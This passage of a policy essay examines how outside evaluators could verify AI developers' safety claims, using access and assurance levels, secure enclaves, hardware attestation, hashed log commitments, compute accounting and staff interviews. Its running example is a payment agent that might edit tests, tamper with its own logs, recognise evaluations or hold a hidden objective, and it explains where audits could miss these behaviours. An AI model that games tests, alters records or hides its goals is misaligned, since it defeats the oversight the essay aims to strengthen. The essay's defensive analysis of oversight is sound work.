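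This scheme would make evaluation reports easier to compare, since a reader who saw "AL2" would know that the evaluators could fine-tune the model. However, the levels partly reflect what developers already do. If developers gave outsiders little access, that could become "best practice", which a developer could then cite as the standard. The levels are expected to be revised as practice changes, but a regulator that adopted them would need to base the minimum level on the access needed to verify a claim, rather than on the access companies have been willing to give.

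The authors also designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator using activations to look for a hidden objective would need AL3, which they describe as experimental. In January, they reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. By November, Goodfire had an agreement to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, though mainly to help OpenAI.

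### A pilot for evidence from inside the model

An evaluator who has activations still needs a method that other people can repeat. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an independent verifier reruns a developer's internal evidence under rules fixed in advance. Their example claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. Alongside ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies:

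- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help
- an activation-patching result that identifies which parts of the model the refusals depend on
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

The verifier repeats each analysis inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The weights stay inside the enclave. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds beforehand, so that the two sides can't agree on easy ones. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, disabling the identified parts has to change refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after comparison has to show an increase. The verifier works within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on one high-end chip,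 and publishes the outcome even if it can't reproduce the evidence.

The thresholds are less demanding than they sound. If the scores for the two kinds of prompt formed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half of the dangerous prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If a model's refusal rate normally varied by 1 percentage point between sets of prompts, a fall from 99 to 97.5 percent would meet the minimum for patching, even though the model would still refuse almost every prompt. The verifier and developer could agree on stricter thresholds but would not be required to.

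Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their pilot might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. A probe can give reproducible results without measuring what its name suggests. They hope that agreement between three methods will guard against this, since each could fail for different reasons. But the verifier runs the developer's code for all three. If the developer labelled the prompts badly, the probe and the before-and-after comparison could both repeat the mistake.

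The pilot also excludes the claims that are hardest to verify. Seth and Sankarapu require a claim that the verifier can settle with a set of test cases it controls, such as "The payment agent does not edit tests when it repairs payment code." This rules out "The payment agent has no hidden objective," because no set of test cases can settle it. They propose the pilot because behavioural evidence can't support absence claims, but the pilot's first results wouldn't support those claims either. Those results would show whether outsiders can reproduce this kind of evidence.

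Even that is currently practical only for models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seth and Sankarapu call full patching on models above 405 billion parameters aspirational, because secure enclaves can't yet run models of that size without prohibitive overhead. The before-and-after comparison also requires the weights from before safety training, which developers are reluctant to expose. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

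### How much deception an audit could rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, and especially how far the auditor had to take the developer's word. They differ from access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor does | What the auditor could miss |
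|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests one system through an API and reads what the developer provides | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some of the developer's tests, interviews staff, and checks that the tested model matches the one in use | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
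| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Monitors training and use continuously, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verifies logs and hardware, inspects sites without warning, and attacks its own checks | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor could report that it had found no tampering by the payment agent in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the developer's own tests and got the same result. It would need AAL-4 to claim that it would probably have caught a well-funded developer determined to cheat. AAL-4 is meant for international agreements, such as one between the United States and China.

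A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Some later work has gone further. METR reports that its *Frontier Risk Report* involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than previous outside evaluations. METR's staff at Anthropic and the evaluators at OpenAI have some of what AAL-2 requires, including internal records and contact with employees. But the published terms don't show that any of them has met every AAL-2 requirement, and none of OpenAI's evaluators can examine whatever they choose, as AAL-3 would require. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily.

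At the proposal's prices, an AAL-2 audit of each of the ten or so companies that received the Commission's safety questions would cost at least $10 million. Developers could easily afford this, but the proposal calls for AAL-3 auditors to get their money from someone other than the company they audit.

A higher assurance level doesn't strengthen a weak scientific method. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer ran a particular probe on the right model and reported every result. But if the probe detected double negatives instead of deception, as one did in the UK's auditing game, those results would not show whether the model was deceptive.

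### Letting evaluators in without letting the weights out

Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders with deep access. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Evaluators are also targets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key was for models that anyone can use, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the theft of a key to unreleased models could do far more damage.

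A taskforce convened by the British defence think tank RUSI lists seven security risks of outside access in a report by Hurel and colleagues. They include theft of the model, tampering with it, learning enough to build a copy, and access that stays open after an evaluation ends. The taskforce recommends matching protections to the particular access instead of restricting all access equally. Google supported the project. The taskforce considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, so a regulator with legal powers would need to adapt its framework.

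The simplest secure arrangement is a room at the developer's offices where evaluators use the developer's computers and nothing leaves without approval. Companies do something similar before mergers, when a small "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and keeps them from the colleagues who set prices. Such a room needs little new technology, and evaluators could read even training data and staff messages there. However, evaluators have to travel, they may not be able to use their own tools, and the developer can watch what they look at.

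With a remote interface, evaluators send code to the developer's servers and receive only the results. To train a probe on the payment agent, an evaluator might submit 2,000 labelled transcripts and a short program. The server would record the activations, train the probe and return its accuracy, without releasing the activations or weights. The developer would still need to limit how much it returned, because researchers have used output probabilities to work out part of a commercial model's internal structure. The developer could also read the evaluator's tests unless it switched off its logging, as the Commission can require it to do.

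A secure enclave could protect both sides, because the developer couldn't read the tests and the evaluator couldn't read the weights. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Both sides also have to trust the enclave, which means trusting the company that made the chip.

Developers and evaluators would also need to agree on what the access labels mean. Hurel and colleagues take their three levels from *Expanding External Access*, but they put the raw chain of thought in AL2 rather than AL1. A developer that promised AL1 access could therefore have to share the raw chain of thought under the original scheme but be free to withhold it under theirs.

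### Is the tested model the one in use?

If the payment agent's developer gave evaluators a careful version of the agent and gave its own engineers a faster, less careful one, the test results could all be accurate but describe a different model from the one the engineers use.

At AAL-2, auditors would look for differences between the tested model and the one in use by comparing their statistical signatures. They would send both models many identical prompts and check whether the answers followed the same pattern. This is cheap and needs only an API. It would probably expose an entirely different model, but not one that had been changed to misbehave on a rare trigger that the prompts didn't include.

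Hardware attestation offers stronger proof. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a different hash. Attestation typically works as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When a server loads the agent, trusted software calculates a hash of the weights and of the program that runs them.
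3. The evaluator sends the server a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the model it tested.

The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old answer. If the hashes match, the evaluator knows that this chip loaded the tested model, provided nobody has broken into the chip. The hash would also have to cover the agent's standing instructions, tools and monitors, because the same weights can behave differently when these change.

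Attestation can't show what other chips are running. A developer could attest to 1,000 servers and run the faster agent on ten more, so a regulator would need a reliable list of all the developer's hardware. The developer also has physical control of the chips and might be able to extract a key, so AAL-4 auditors would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Developers also update their models often, and each new version would need a new comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests certificates that lapse automatically when something important changes, but nobody has agreed on how large the change must be.

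### A hash can't reveal a missing record

A developer can also use hashes to protect logs, by publishing a log's hash now and revealing the log later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Nobody can practically reconstruct a long log from its hash, or find a different log with the same hash. If a record is short enough to guess, such as "yes" or "no", the developer has to add a secret random number before hashing it. Otherwise outsiders could hash both answers and see which one matches.

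Take a log of three runs of the payment agent:

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed the code |
| 2 | Edited the test |
| 3 | Fixed the code |

On 30 September, the developer publishes the log's hash. In November, a regulator asks for the log. If the developer has meanwhile changed run 2 to "Fixed the code", the regulator will calculate a different hash and know that someone altered the record.

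Now suppose the developer deleted run 2 on 29 September, renumbered run 3, and published the hash of the remaining two runs on 30 September. In November, it reveals the two-run log, and the hash matches. The regulator has proof that the log hasn't changed since 30 September, but no evidence that it was complete.

Committing earlier narrows this gap. The developer could hash each run as it finished, include the previous run's hash in the calculation, and send the latest value to the regulator every hour. To delete run 2 later, the developer would have to change every subsequent hash, including ones the regulator already held. The same precaution would help against an agent that tampers with its own records. Hourly hashes stored elsewhere could have revealed any changes agents made to the message board before OpenAI copied it after the Hugging Face breach, which a hash of the copy couldn't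 have done. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure.

Commitments also make random checks more reliable. A developer can combine the hashes of a million transcripts in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. The developer publishes that hash, and the auditor then picks transcripts at random. For each one, the developer reveals about 20 other hashes to prove that it belonged to the original million. Because the auditor chooses after the commitment, the developer can't edit only the transcripts it has to show.

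All this takes very little computing power. Deletion is a harder problem, because developers sometimes have to delete records, for example to comply with privacy law. The hash would show that a transcript had once existed, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the developer deleted it to comply with the law or to hide evidence.

A commitment also can't cover a run that never entered the log. To detect unlogged runs, auditors need a record that the developer's logging system doesn't control. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests compute accounting, which compares the work a developer reports with the capacity of its chips. Suppose the chips could supply 10 million hours of computing in a month and the logs account for 9.9 million. The missing 100,000 hours would be too few for a secret training run that needed 2 million, but enough for a million unlogged runs of the payment agent if a repair task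 takes a tenth of an hour. Compute accounting is therefore much better at exposing hidden training than hidden test results.

### Proving that a calculation took place

A developer might also leave the logs unchanged but report a probe score that it never calculated. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out by showing an outsider that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. The outsider has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the chip or the developer. However, producing such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, and the technique isn't yet practical for the largest models.

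Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. In one approach, the developer commits to saved versions of the model, along with the data and settings it used between them. The auditor then repeats some of the stages and checks whether each leads to the next saved version. If training had 1,000 stages and the developer misreported 10 of them, an auditor who repeated 50 at random would have about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the training, which could be very expensive for a large model.

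The repeated stages wouldn't match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently. The auditor would have to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide small changes among them. Even so, a partial check could help determine whether graders ever saw the payment agent's reasoning, since the auditor would be running the real grading code on the real data.

### Interviews and redactions

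Employees can reveal what is missing from the records. An engineer may know that a second agent exists, or that a colleague reran a test until it gave the desired result. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests rewarding employees who expose hidden computing or other deception.

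Interviews cost little, but they work only if staff feel safe talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Private interviews would offer some protection, though a developer could sometimes guess the source from what an evaluator published. Employees can also be wrong, so evaluators would still have to check what they say.

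Even a well-informed evaluator may not be able to publish the evidence. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which would support a developer's claim without exposing secrets. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the developer's. That trust is safer if they know what the evaluator couldn't see and what the developer removed. Under the terms Anthropic announced, METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden information.

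Even when a redaction is disclosed, readers can't tell whether the missing passage changes the conclusion. The evaluator could publish a hash of the full report alongside the redacted one. If a court or regulator later obtained the full version, it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. When a developer refuses access altogether without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when a company withholds its records. This gives an honest developer a reason to cooperate, but it could also punish one that withheld something for a sound security reason it couldn't explain.

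### One absence claim with every safeguard

Suppose the payment agent's developer accepts all of these proposals and claims that the agent has no hidden objective. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own testers, chips attest to the model, the developer commits to its logs every hour, and staff speak to evaluators in private.

The evaluators could split the claim into parts that they can investigate, such as the four claims about subversion that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The safeguards would help with some of these much more than others:

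| Narrower claim | Doubts the safeguards would reduce | Doubts that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The developer hid training data or described its graders falsely | Nobody recognised what a reward was teaching |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The developer tested another model or dropped bad results | The model recognised the tests, or nobody found the trigger |
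| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | The developer deleted or edited transcripts | Nobody recognised an attempt in the transcripts |
| Written reasoning would reveal subversion | Evaluators saw only summaries | The model can do the relevant work without writing it down |

The doubts in the middle column concern the developer's honesty and care, while those in the right column would remain even if everyone at the company were honest. The agent could have a hidden objective even if all four claims were true, because it might have acquired one by accident and not yet had an opportunity to act on it.

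A calculation shows how much proof of genuineness is worth. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10 percent estimate that the agent has a hidden objective. The developer's tool finds nothing, but the regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this result isn't genuine, in which case it would look clean regardless. If the tool detects a share d of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, an agent with a hidden objective would get a clean result with probability 0.2 + 0.8(1 − d). If the result is certainly genuine, that probability falls to 1 − d. The regulator's estimate after the clean result would be:

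| Tool's detection rate | Result may not be genuine | Result certainly genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 0.55% |
| 74% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 22% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

Proving the result genuine cuts the estimated remaining risk by almost four fifths with the best tool, but by less than half a percentage point with the worst, which does about as well as the auditing agent did on AuditBench's hardest models. Proof would help somewhat more if the developer knew about the objective and so had a stronger motive to fake the result.
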